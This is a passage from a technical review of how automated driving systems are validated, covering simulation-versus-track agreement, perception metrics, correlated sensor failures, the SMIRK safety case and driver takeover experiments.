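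The team built a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. They generated 1,294 cases with Scenic, the scenario language described earlier, and 2% were unsafe in simulation. They then chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones close to unsafe cases, and two with only safe cases around them.

On the track, a Lincoln MKZ ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, and a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The equipment could not release the dummy automatically after a set delay, so somebody started a countdown when the car moved off and released it by hand. About eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half day for around 25 runs. The 23 runs in the results came out like this:

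| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (8 runs of two cases) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (15 runs of five cases) | 1 | 14 |

Real-world runs matched the simulation 62.5% of the time for cases simulated as unsafe and 93.3% of the time for cases simulated as safe. Both unsafe cases produced some safe runs and some unsafe ones, and in one unsafe run the car hit the dummy. Only one run was unsafe after a safe simulation (false confidence). In that run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

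The sample is small. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones.

Even if a simulator is usually right about safe cases, as the 93.3% suggests, it can miss most of the real failures when failures are rare. This simulator passed about 1,268 cases and failed about 26. If the track percentages applied to all of them, running each case once would produce about 85 unsafe runs among the passed cases and 16 among the failed ones. More than four-fifths of the real failures would then be in cases that nobody had reason to investigate. The true share is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs behind the 93.3% came from cases chosen for being close to unsafe ones, and the one failure was among those ten.

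Some of the disagreement came from the track tests, because a dummy released by hand doesn't start at exactly the right moment. Fremont and colleagues therefore took four runs, measured how the dummy had actually moved and simulated each run five more times using those measurements. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4. Averaged over a whole path, the mismatch between real and simulated paths was about a metre.

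If engineers could show that the mismatch between the simulation and the real car never exceeds some small amount, they could extend a guarantee from simulation to the real car by adding that amount as a margin. Here the margin would be about as wide as the street, and the team concluded that its simulator was not accurate enough for this purpose.

The track runs were still useful for finding faults. The team attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, where Apollo switched back and forth between yielding and going first, and one to a wrong prediction. The collision followed a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

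### One small car in four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulated and physical verdicts across several types of test. The tests used a small-scale car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on indoor tracks. One driving system was an end-to-end network trained on real camera images, and the other was a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. For the mixed-reality tests, software drew virtual objects into the camera images and, in the depth data, kept whichever surface was closer, real or virtual.

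The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane:

| System and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
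| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator produced both false alarms and missed failures, even for the same driving system. With obstacles on the bend, the end-to-end network failed every software-in-the-loop run but no real one. In the unfamiliar room, it passed in simulation but failed in reality. The team thinks the simulated images probably hid the visual changes that confused the network in the real room. A developer could not correct for such errors by assuming the simulator is always too strict or always too lenient.

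To find out why the modular system failed on the bend, the team gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, so perception had caused the failures. In separate steering tests, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. This large actuation error did not change whether runs succeeded on this course, but the simulation missed every failure because its sensor data were too clean.

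Mixed reality matched the real failure count on every course, but nearly everything in those tests was real. There were few runs, and the real failure rate on the bend depends partly on the team's rule of continuing until it had at least four successes. Results for a small car in a room also may not carry over to a motorway, where the sensors have to detect a car at 100 metres.

### Simulators that disagree with one another

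Comparing two simulators is cheaper because it requires no track. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Of the three scores that guided the search for failures, one was consistent between the simulators, another was mostly consistent and the third was much less consistent. The study suggests that scores agree better when they do not depend on simulator-specific components such as sensors. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping system drove the same 70-metre road in three simulators and failed in two.

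*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. It tested Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, and FrenetiX, a motion planner. The simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

Such percentages can overstate how useful the simple simulator is. If a detailed simulator fails 2% of cases, a program that passes every case without simulating anything will agree with it 98% of the time. The simple simulator needs to find the same failures as the detailed one, and for cut-ins it did not. Sorokin and colleagues counted a cut-in as a failure if the time to collision fell below half a second, which at a closing speed of 10 m/s means a gap of less than 5 metres. In six searches, the simple simulator ran 3,675 cut-ins and found no failure that the detailed one confirmed. Searches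 of the same length in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 cut-ins.

The simple simulator gives Autoware Mini the exact positions of other vehicles and simplifies the car's motion, but it can still save time if engineers know when to trust it. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict when its results would agree with the detailed simulator's, and ran the other cases in the detailed simulator. This raised the average number of confirmed cut-in failures per search from 129 to 177.

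The tests used no physical car, so the detailed simulator may be wrong about some of these failures. When two simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong about the real car, but both may be wrong even when they agree, for example if both use a tyre model that ignores standing water.

### Assessing whether a simulation is credible

Before an authority accepts simulated results, the manufacturer has to show that its toolchain (the simulator and the models and programs used with it) is good enough for the purpose, which is called a credibility assessment. For the cut-in, the manufacturer might compare simulated and measured braking distances, then explain why they should also match at speeds it did not test.

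UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international work on vehicle rules, scheduled two sets of rules for automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers frameworks for simulation credibility in its guidance on test environments. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. This gives the manufacturer's justification of its simulator more weight than any fixed score for realism.

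The draft guidance is meant to help authorities interpret the requirements consistently. The UN's vehicle forum is to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Earlier UNECE guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure allows idealised perception, so passing it does not show that perception is robust, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey. In the small-car experiment, for example, clean simulated sensor data hid all four failures on the bend.

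Assessments of this kind mainly show that particular simulated components or measurements match real ones under the conditions tested. They can support a claim about braking distance, for example, but they don't show that the whole car would pass and fail the same cut-ins on a real road as in simulation.

Extending the results to higher speeds is especially difficult because engineers want to avoid the dangerous physical tests this would require. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), the real vehicle attempted a reversing turn at only about 6 m/s because a failed attempt could end in a rollover. GoMentum's test streets limit speeds to under 30 mph (13 m/s). Both comparisons therefore provide little evidence about how well simulated results would hold for a cut-in at 25 m/s.

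### How many physical runs it would take

To show that simulation and track tests agree on which cases pass, a developer has to run the same cases in both and count how many pass only in simulation and how many pass only on the track. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the cases passed in simulation would fail in reality takes about 300 track runs without a failure, by the rule of three. At the pace of the GoMentum tests, 300 runs of a single scenario would take eight people 12 days.

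Even a false-confidence rate of 1 in 1,000 would be too high to support an estimated crash rate of one in a million cut-ins, because it would add about 1,000 crashes per million to the simulator's estimate of one. The same simulator could still be very useful for finding faults, because engineers can check each reported failure on a track and discard the false alarms. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* similarly judged a simulator's fidelity by the purpose of the test.

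Paired runs can also correct a simulated average. Among the approaches that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues discuss is Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique called control variates. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

corrected average = track average + (average of all simulations − average of the paired simulations)

Suppose the smallest gap between the cars averages 3.0 metres in 20 track runs, 3.4 metres in simulations of the same 20 cases and 4.0 metres in 10,000 simulations. The corrected average is 3.0 + (4.0 − 3.4), or 3.6 metres. This correction requires the 20 cases to be a random sample of the 10,000. With the best weighting, a correlation of 0.9 between the track results and their paired simulations makes each track run as informative as about five, while a correlation of 0.3 adds almost nothing. The correction works much less well for rare crashes, because 20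 track runs will almost certainly include none.

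## Measuring how well the vehicle perceives

Clean simulated sensor data can hide failures, as in the small-car experiment, so engineers also test perception separately on recordings of real traffic. People label each recording by drawing a box around every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. The engineers treat these labels as the truth and compare them with the boxes the perception software produces from the same recording.

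### Matching detections to labels

The software's box never lines up exactly with the label, so engineers need a rule for what counts as a match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the car that cuts in is 4.5 metres long and the software places it 1 metre too far ahead. Seen from above, the boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together cover 5.5 metres, so the IoU is 0.64.

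Whether this detection counts as a success depends on the test. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of a lidar detector, requires an IoU of 0.5, so the detection passes. The benchmark for KITTI, a widely used collection of road recordings, requires 0.7 for cars, so the same box counts as two errors, a false positive (a detection that matches no object) and a false negative (a missed object). Yet the box's inaccuracy would barely affect the planner's braking calculation. With half a second's delay, the planner would calculate a required deceleration of 3.1 m/s² instead of 3.3.

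Two ratios summarise the matches:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all labelled objects

If a recording contains 1,000 labelled cars and the software reports 950, of which 900 match, its precision is about 95% and its recall is 90%. The software attaches a confidence score to each detection, and engineers choose a cutoff below which detections are discarded. Raising this cutoff usually raises precision and lowers recall. Most benchmarks report average precision, which averages the precision over all levels of recall.

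The labels can also be wrong. In the lidar study, 1,536 of the car detections that were counted as false but passed an uncertainty check had almost no overlap with any labelled object. Some may have been real cars that nobody had labelled, but the study did not measure how many.

### Why a high average can hide a dangerous miss

Recall counts every missed detection equally, even though some misses are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a car approaches a standing pedestrian at 15 m/s and receives ten camera images a second. If the software misses the pedestrian in one image at 80 metres, the braking needed to stop in time rises from 1.41 to 1.43 m/s². If it misses the pedestrian in ten consecutive images from 15 metres, the car reaches the pedestrian before it starts to brake, although braking at 7.5 m/s² a second earlier would have been enough. Those ten misses lower recall by the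 same amount as ten separate misses at 80 metres.

Most systems tolerate isolated misses because a tracker keeps a record of each object from one image to the next. In an example with a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and calculates that another five lead to a crash. The safety of that system depends on how often 14 misses occur in a row, which recall doesn't measure.

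*The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety argument that connects the two levels. It describes each dangerous sequence as a combination of error patterns in single images, then uses the probabilities of those patterns to calculate an upper limit on the probability of the sequence. Errors other than missed objects can also be dangerous. For example, if the software repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, it may also misjudge the car's speed, and the planner may then turn left across its path.

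### Weighting errors by the braking they require

Several newer metrics give more weight to objects that matter for the driving task. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes a model that gives every object three scores from 0 to 1, for how close it is, whether its path leads to a collision, and how soon that collision would happen. A weighted sum of these scores, with weights that someone has to choose, determines how much the object counts in recall and precision. A missed car on a collision course then lowers recall much more than a missed car parked across the street.

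Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units instead. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake in each image to avoid a collision, and keep the highest value. In the cut-in, with their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the automated car must brake at 2.9 m/s² if it detects the other car at a gap of 20 metres. Detecting it half a second later raises this to 4.2 m/s², and one second later to 7.1 m/s².

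For a non-existent object, the measure is the average braking it would cause multiplied by how long it lasts. In one recording, a tracker reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds ahead of a car travelling at about 8 m/s. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but over the 19 seconds it added up to 7.2 m/s, nearly all of the car's speed.

Between 65% and 93% of the errors in two large collections of recordings fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues had chosen for a critical error. An ordinary score would have counted all of them in full. Their metric can also understate the danger of an error, because it uses the recorded movements. One detector missed a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the highest braking requirement was only 2.4 m/s² because both cars slowed to a stop. An automated car that relied on that detector might not have slowed. Kaul and colleagues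 therefore say that their metrics do not replace closed-loop tests.

Weighted scores don't always change which detector looks best. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects in zones defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and also takes detection time into account. It reports four pairs of results for 3D detection and tracking:

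| Precision | Safety score |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.52 | 0.58 |

Both scores give the same ranking. However, the second and third results have similar precision, while one has a safety score more than twice the other's. A developer who looked only at precision might have considered them almost equally good.

### Two sensors and one missed car

Developers rarely rely on a single sensor. Suppose a camera and a radar, each with its own software, each miss 1 in 1,000 cars that cut in. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same car once in a million cases. A developer could then show that each sensor is good enough with a few thousand recorded cut-ins instead of millions.

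Now suppose that 5% of the misses have a cause that affects both sensors, such as heavy spray. The joint rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, which is some fifty times worse. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two sensors with the same small miss rate p:

joint rate ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With p = 0.001:

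| Correlation | Both sensors miss the car, per million cut-ins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.5 | about 500 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

If failures of the two subsystems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed had a correlation of 0.05, both would fail together about once in 640,000 hours, instead of once in a billion hours.

For a joint rate near one in a million, the correlation ρ must be no higher than about 0.001. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving this takes about as much data as testing the joint rate directly. For the cut-in, either approach takes roughly three million cases.

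The formula also assumes that the car reacts if either sensor reports an object. This reduces misses but doubles the opportunities for braking when nothing is there. If the car reacts only when both sensors report an object, it brakes unnecessarily less often but misses any object that either sensor misses.

### How often sensors miss the same objects

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired neural networks that recognised handwritten letters or small photographs. Even when the two networks had different designs and learned from different images, the correlation was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. The team could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate. Showing the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a rough substitute for different sensors, reduced the correlation further,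 but not enough to reduce the amount of test data needed by as much as hoped.

These were toy problems, and real sensors differ more from one another than two networks that look at the same picture. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide evidence from real traffic. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a public collection of city driving, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last two columns of this table follow from their percentages:

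| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same object more often than independent detectors would have. Across all distances, both missed 23.0% of cars, compared with the 12.1% expected if their misses were independent.

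The miss rates are high partly because the labels include distant and hidden objects, and because a detection whose box overlaps the label too little counts as a miss. An object behind a van is hard for both sensors to detect, which explains some of the correlation. The table can't show how the sensors would behave at a miss rate of one in 1,000. But even its lowest correlation, 0.16, would make the joint miss rate in the cut-in example about 160 times higher than if the sensors' misses were independent.

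Some faults affect the combined result even when the sensors are of different types. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, and sensors that are slightly out of alignment. A lidar turned by one degree still appears to work normally, but it shifts the measured position of a car 100 metres ahead by 1.75 metres to one side, about half the width of a lane.

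Another reason counting sensors is a poor measure of redundancy is that their capabilities overlap but aren't equivalent, as *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) explains. Engineers therefore need to check which capabilities remain when a sensor fails. If the camera fails during the cut-in, the radar may still detect a car at 15 m/s but can't detect the lane marking that the car is crossing.

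### A complete safety argument for one detector

Carmakers seldom publish the full argument for why their perception is good enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. The paper follows AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. The six stages of AMLAS cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the complete system. Together they produce 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

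SMIRK works as follows:

1. A radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. A monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If every check passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team limited SMIRK to a narrow operational design domain of rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h (19 m/s), with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team simulated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. It used three of the human figures for training, two for internal tests and three for the final verification. Engineers who had not developed the network carried out the final verification.

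The table compares four requirements with the results on the verification images:

| Requirement | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At least two misses in no more than 1% of five-image sequences, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

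The last row doesn't support Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK with its monitor met all the requirements. Under their written requirement, at most 1% of sequences may have more than one miss, but they checked the result against a limit of 3%. Neither version meets the requirements as written, because the network alone produces too many false detections and the version with the monitor has too many sequences with repeated misses.

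The team then tested the whole system. SMIRK braked in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake for any of the shapes. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in under 8 metres, so stopping distance alone does not explain the crash. The team reports no delay between the radar's warning and the braking, but the warning itself may have come late.

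The limits on errors also reflect SMIRK's role as a driver's assistant. Borg and colleagues judged missing a pedestrian highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and unnecessary emergency braking almost uncontrollable. They therefore allowed far more misses than false detections. An automated driving system has no supervising driver to brake after a miss, so its developer could not justify the same limits on those grounds.

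Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulated landscape hardly varied apart from the clouds, so it contained few things that the network might misclassify as a person. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. SMIRK was not designed to recognise people sitting or lying on the road. Because the industrial partners were worried about liability, the team removed most records of who had contributed what, and it accepts that this weakens the evidence.

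### The monitor and the construction worker

A run-time monitor checks the perception software while the car is driving, when there are no labels to compare the software's output with. SMIRK's monitor uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unlike the training data.

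On the verification images within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false detections by 93%, from 330 to 23, and rejected every simple shape. It also rejected 1.8% of the correct detections, which raised misses from 210 to 2,972. It therefore discarded nine correct detections for every false one it removed. That ratio would be different on a real road, where most images contain no pedestrian in the car's path.

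In Borg and colleagues' detailed results, all 2,762 misses added by the monitor were within 50 metres, where a miss is most dangerous, and 2,546 involved the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. His clothing may explain this, because the figures used for training wore casual or business clothes. In the internal tests, where the figures were dressed like those in training, the monitor added only 20 misses. It seemed to have almost no side effects until it was tested on a new kind of pedestrian, which is the situation it should help with.

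A monitor also has to trigger a sensible response. When the monitor rejects a detection, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the scenario. This prevents braking for a traffic cone, but it is the wrong response to an unfamiliar person. An automated car could instead treat the object as a real obstacle of unknown type and slow down, but it would then brake unnecessarily more often.

### Feeding measured errors into planner tests

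Engineers can use measured perception errors to test the planner without simulating camera images. They run the perception software on labelled recordings, fit a statistical model to its errors, and add errors drawn from that model to the exact positions in a traffic simulator. Warner and colleagues did something similar in their simulated truck tests. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a framework for injecting false perceptions that does not depend on a particular component.

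The error model has to reproduce how long errors last. On its own, SMIRK's network missed the pedestrian in about 0.14% of images taken from within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. Most of the misses involved pedestrians partly outside the image, and someone at the edge of one image is usually still there in the next.

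Suppose that during the cut-in the software misses the other car in 2% of images, at ten images a second. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it for a whole second is about 1 in 10¹⁷, so a simulation would never include such a case. If each miss makes a miss in the next image 80% likely, the probability is about 1 in 370. At a gap of 20 metres, an extra second's delay means the car must brake at or beyond the limit of most tyres. Two error models with the same recall could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same planner.

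An error model can only reproduce errors that occurred in the recordings. It may also miss errors caused by the car's own actions. For example, if the car brakes and its nose dips, the camera's angle to the road changes, which may cause errors that a recording of steady driving did not contain.

### Systems without a list of objects

An end-to-end network may not output detections that can be matched with labels, in which case precision and recall cannot be calculated. The tester then has to judge perception by what the car does.

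Philion and colleagues took a step in this direction with a metric, discussed by Kaul and colleagues, that measures how much a planner's path changes when it receives the labelled objects instead of the detected ones. An error that doesn't change the path doesn't affect the score. The metric still requires a list of objects, but a tester could apply the same idea to images. They would edit a recording to erase the car that cuts in, run the end-to-end network on both versions and measure how soon its braking commands differ. If the commands never differ, the network either didn't detect the car or didn't respond to it.

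Faults in an end-to-end driving network are harder to repair because late braking, for example, could come from poor perception or a poor decision. Some developers train a small extra network to predict the positions of objects from the driving network's internal values. If it succeeds, those values contain the information, but the driving decision may not use it.

Networks that combine data from several sensors before detecting anything pose a similar problem, because nobody can read off how much they rely on each sensor. To address this, Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of the camera and the lidar at each position around the car, using distance, direction and the density of lidar points. Engineers can inspect the resulting map before the car drives, so they can check at least part of how the network weighs its sensors. Adding the map to four existing networks improved their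 average precision modestly, by up to 1.3 percentage points.

### Whether recordings can represent the road

Every figure so far describes a particular set of recordings. *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023), a review of testing methods, argues that no test can cover everything a car may meet, because cars drive in an open world.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much labelled data a direct proof would need, using German figures for 2019. Their most favourable estimate runs as follows:

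1. Human drivers cover about 250 million kilometres per death. With one image every 10 metres, that is 25 billion images.
2. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes three times as many.
3. The team assumes that the public will expect automated cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, which multiplies the number by ten.
4. Perception may cause only half of the permitted deaths, which doubles the number again.

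The result is 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year, assuming five minutes of work per image at the German minimum wage. Some of the assumptions are rough, and counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed to about a hundredth, but that would still be about 15 billion labelled images.

Engineers could label only the images that matter, since most of a quiet drive contains nothing the car could hit. Gottschalk and colleagues object that some fatal crashes began in situations a person would have considered harmless, so leaving out such images assumes part of what the test should prove. The relevance-weighted metrics have the same weakness if engineers use them to decide which recordings to keep.

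Developers can also restrict where the car drives. A data set can represent a dry motorway in daylight much better than every road in every season, and engineers can list the conditions the data must include. SMIRK's roads, weather and traffic were about as simple as possible, and its data met a written list of requirements, but a single new figure in work clothes still changed the monitor's results.

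Gottschalk and colleagues accept indirect arguments as long as somebody carefully checks their assumptions. For perception, this means reporting results separately for each relevant condition, such as distance, weather and type of road user, and then estimating how often each condition occurs on the road. For example, a car might detect 99.9% of vehicles that cut in on dry days and 98% in heavy spray. If one cut-in in 100 happens in heavy spray, spray accounts for about a sixth of all misses, but if one in ten does, it accounts for more than two-thirds. Developers can measure the detection rates from the recordings, but they need traffic and weather data from the roads where the car will drive to estimate how often cut-ins happen in spray.

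## Experiments with human drivers and road users

Even an automated car that detects every vehicle may depend on people. A passenger may have to take over the driving, a remote assistant may have to explain a blocked road, and a pedestrian has to guess whether the car will stop. Human-factors researchers run experiments on how people behave in these roles. Their work also provides a standard for judging the car, because regulators want to know whether a competent human driver would have avoided a crash the car was in.

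### How a takeover experiment works

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, perhaps playing a game on a phone, while the simulated car drives itself. An alarm then sounds, for example because two crashed vehicles block the lane ahead. The researchers record how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. This takeover time includes noticing the alarm, understanding the scene, choosing a response and moving hands and feet to the controls. The time budget is the time between the alarm and the car reaching the obstacle or some other limit of the automation.

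*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions and averaged 2.72 seconds. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and so no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on how fast drivers think they need to act, as well as on how fast they can.

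To find out what speeds people up or slows them down, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with nothing else to do | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film, instead of none | +0.29 s |
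| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

None of these times is short enough for the cut-in. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 27 metres in 2.72 seconds, but the other car is only 20 metres ahead. Even the average for highly urgent situations, 2.25 seconds, is too long. A Level 3 system therefore has to handle the cut-in itself and can ask for a takeover only when it approaches a limit that it can recognise early, such as the end of the motorway. According to one earlier review summarised by Zhang and colleagues, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.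 At 25 m/s, the car travels 175 metres in 7 seconds and 250 metres in 10, so the system has to recognise the limit at least that far ahead.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it examined how long people take to take over, not how well they do it. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second and swerves into the next lane has a short takeover time but has made the situation worse. To judge quality, researchers can record how hard the driver braked, how far the car strayed from its lane and whether it hit anything.

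*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reviews takeover time, time budget and takeover performance together. Longer time budgets generally go with slower takeovers but better performance. A developer who judged a design by takeover time alone might choose a shorter warning, and drivers would take over faster but perform worse.

Averages also hide slow individuals, as Martens and Zhang warned. If 19 volunteers take over in 2.5 seconds and one takes 7 seconds, the average is about 2.7 seconds, but a time budget of 5 seconds would be too short for one driver in 20. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to increase the differences between drivers.

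### What alert volunteers cannot show

Volunteers in a simulator know that researchers are watching and probably expect something to happen. After one takeover, they respond a second faster to the next. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) reused data from a Canadian simulator experiment in which 52 participants each faced three possible collisions at junctions. They used only each participant's first response, because reaction times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition.

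An hour-long experiment can't reproduce the trust or boredom that the owner of an automated car may develop over months of trouble-free driving before the first urgent request to take over. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis didn't report how drowsy the participants were or how long the car had been driving itself, so Zhang and colleagues could not estimate the effect of either. Even people whose job is to watch the road can look away, as the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 did.

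Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators did not give significantly different takeover times, which gives some support to using simple ones. But only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so this mainly shows that takeover times are similar across simulators.

Another limitation is sample size, since many studies had only about 20 participants. If all 20 take over successfully, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Such an experiment works well for comparing two alarms, but it can't show that only one takeover in 10,000 will fail.

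### Monitoring the person in the driver's seat

In *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021) expect the driver of a Level 3 car to be ready to take over at any time, given enough warning, so the car needs a way to detect whether the driver can respond.

A camera facing the driver can record eyelids, head position and gaze direction, but engineers have to infer readiness from these signs. The meta-analysis suggests that gaze is not the best of them, because holding a device delayed takeovers far more than looking at a fixed screen did. A monitor that checked only whether the driver was watching the road would flag a driver watching a film on a fixed screen, but might miss one holding a phone in their lap.

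The rules on driver monitoring are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that follows vehicle regulation, summarises a May 2026 proposal to amend the draft UN regulation on automated driving systems. One paragraph would refer to a gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task, which could include the mirrors as well as the road ahead. European Union rules exempt fully automated vehicles from monitoring the driver's availability.

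Monitoring is useful only if the car can do something when nobody responds. The code of practice calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring the car to the safest state possible in the situation, for example by stopping. A Level 4 function needs one by definition. A Level 3 function is defined on the assumption that the driver will respond, but the code still recommends one for product liability reasons. It also warns that the car may have to perform the manoeuvre with less information than usual, since a sensor failure may have caused the takeover request.

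### Remote assistants and pedestrians

A car without a driver may need help from a remote assistant, who sees its camera images and gives advice while the system continues to drive. This can't help with the cut-in, because the cars would collide within two seconds. It is suitable when the car can wait, such as when a delivery van blocks the lane. Experiments on remote assistance need to measure how quickly an assistant understands an unfamiliar scene, how often the advice is wrong and how workload affects both. If each of 100 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes two minutes, they create 200 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy more than three assistants without a break. A power cut that switches off the traffic lights could make most of the cars send requests at once.

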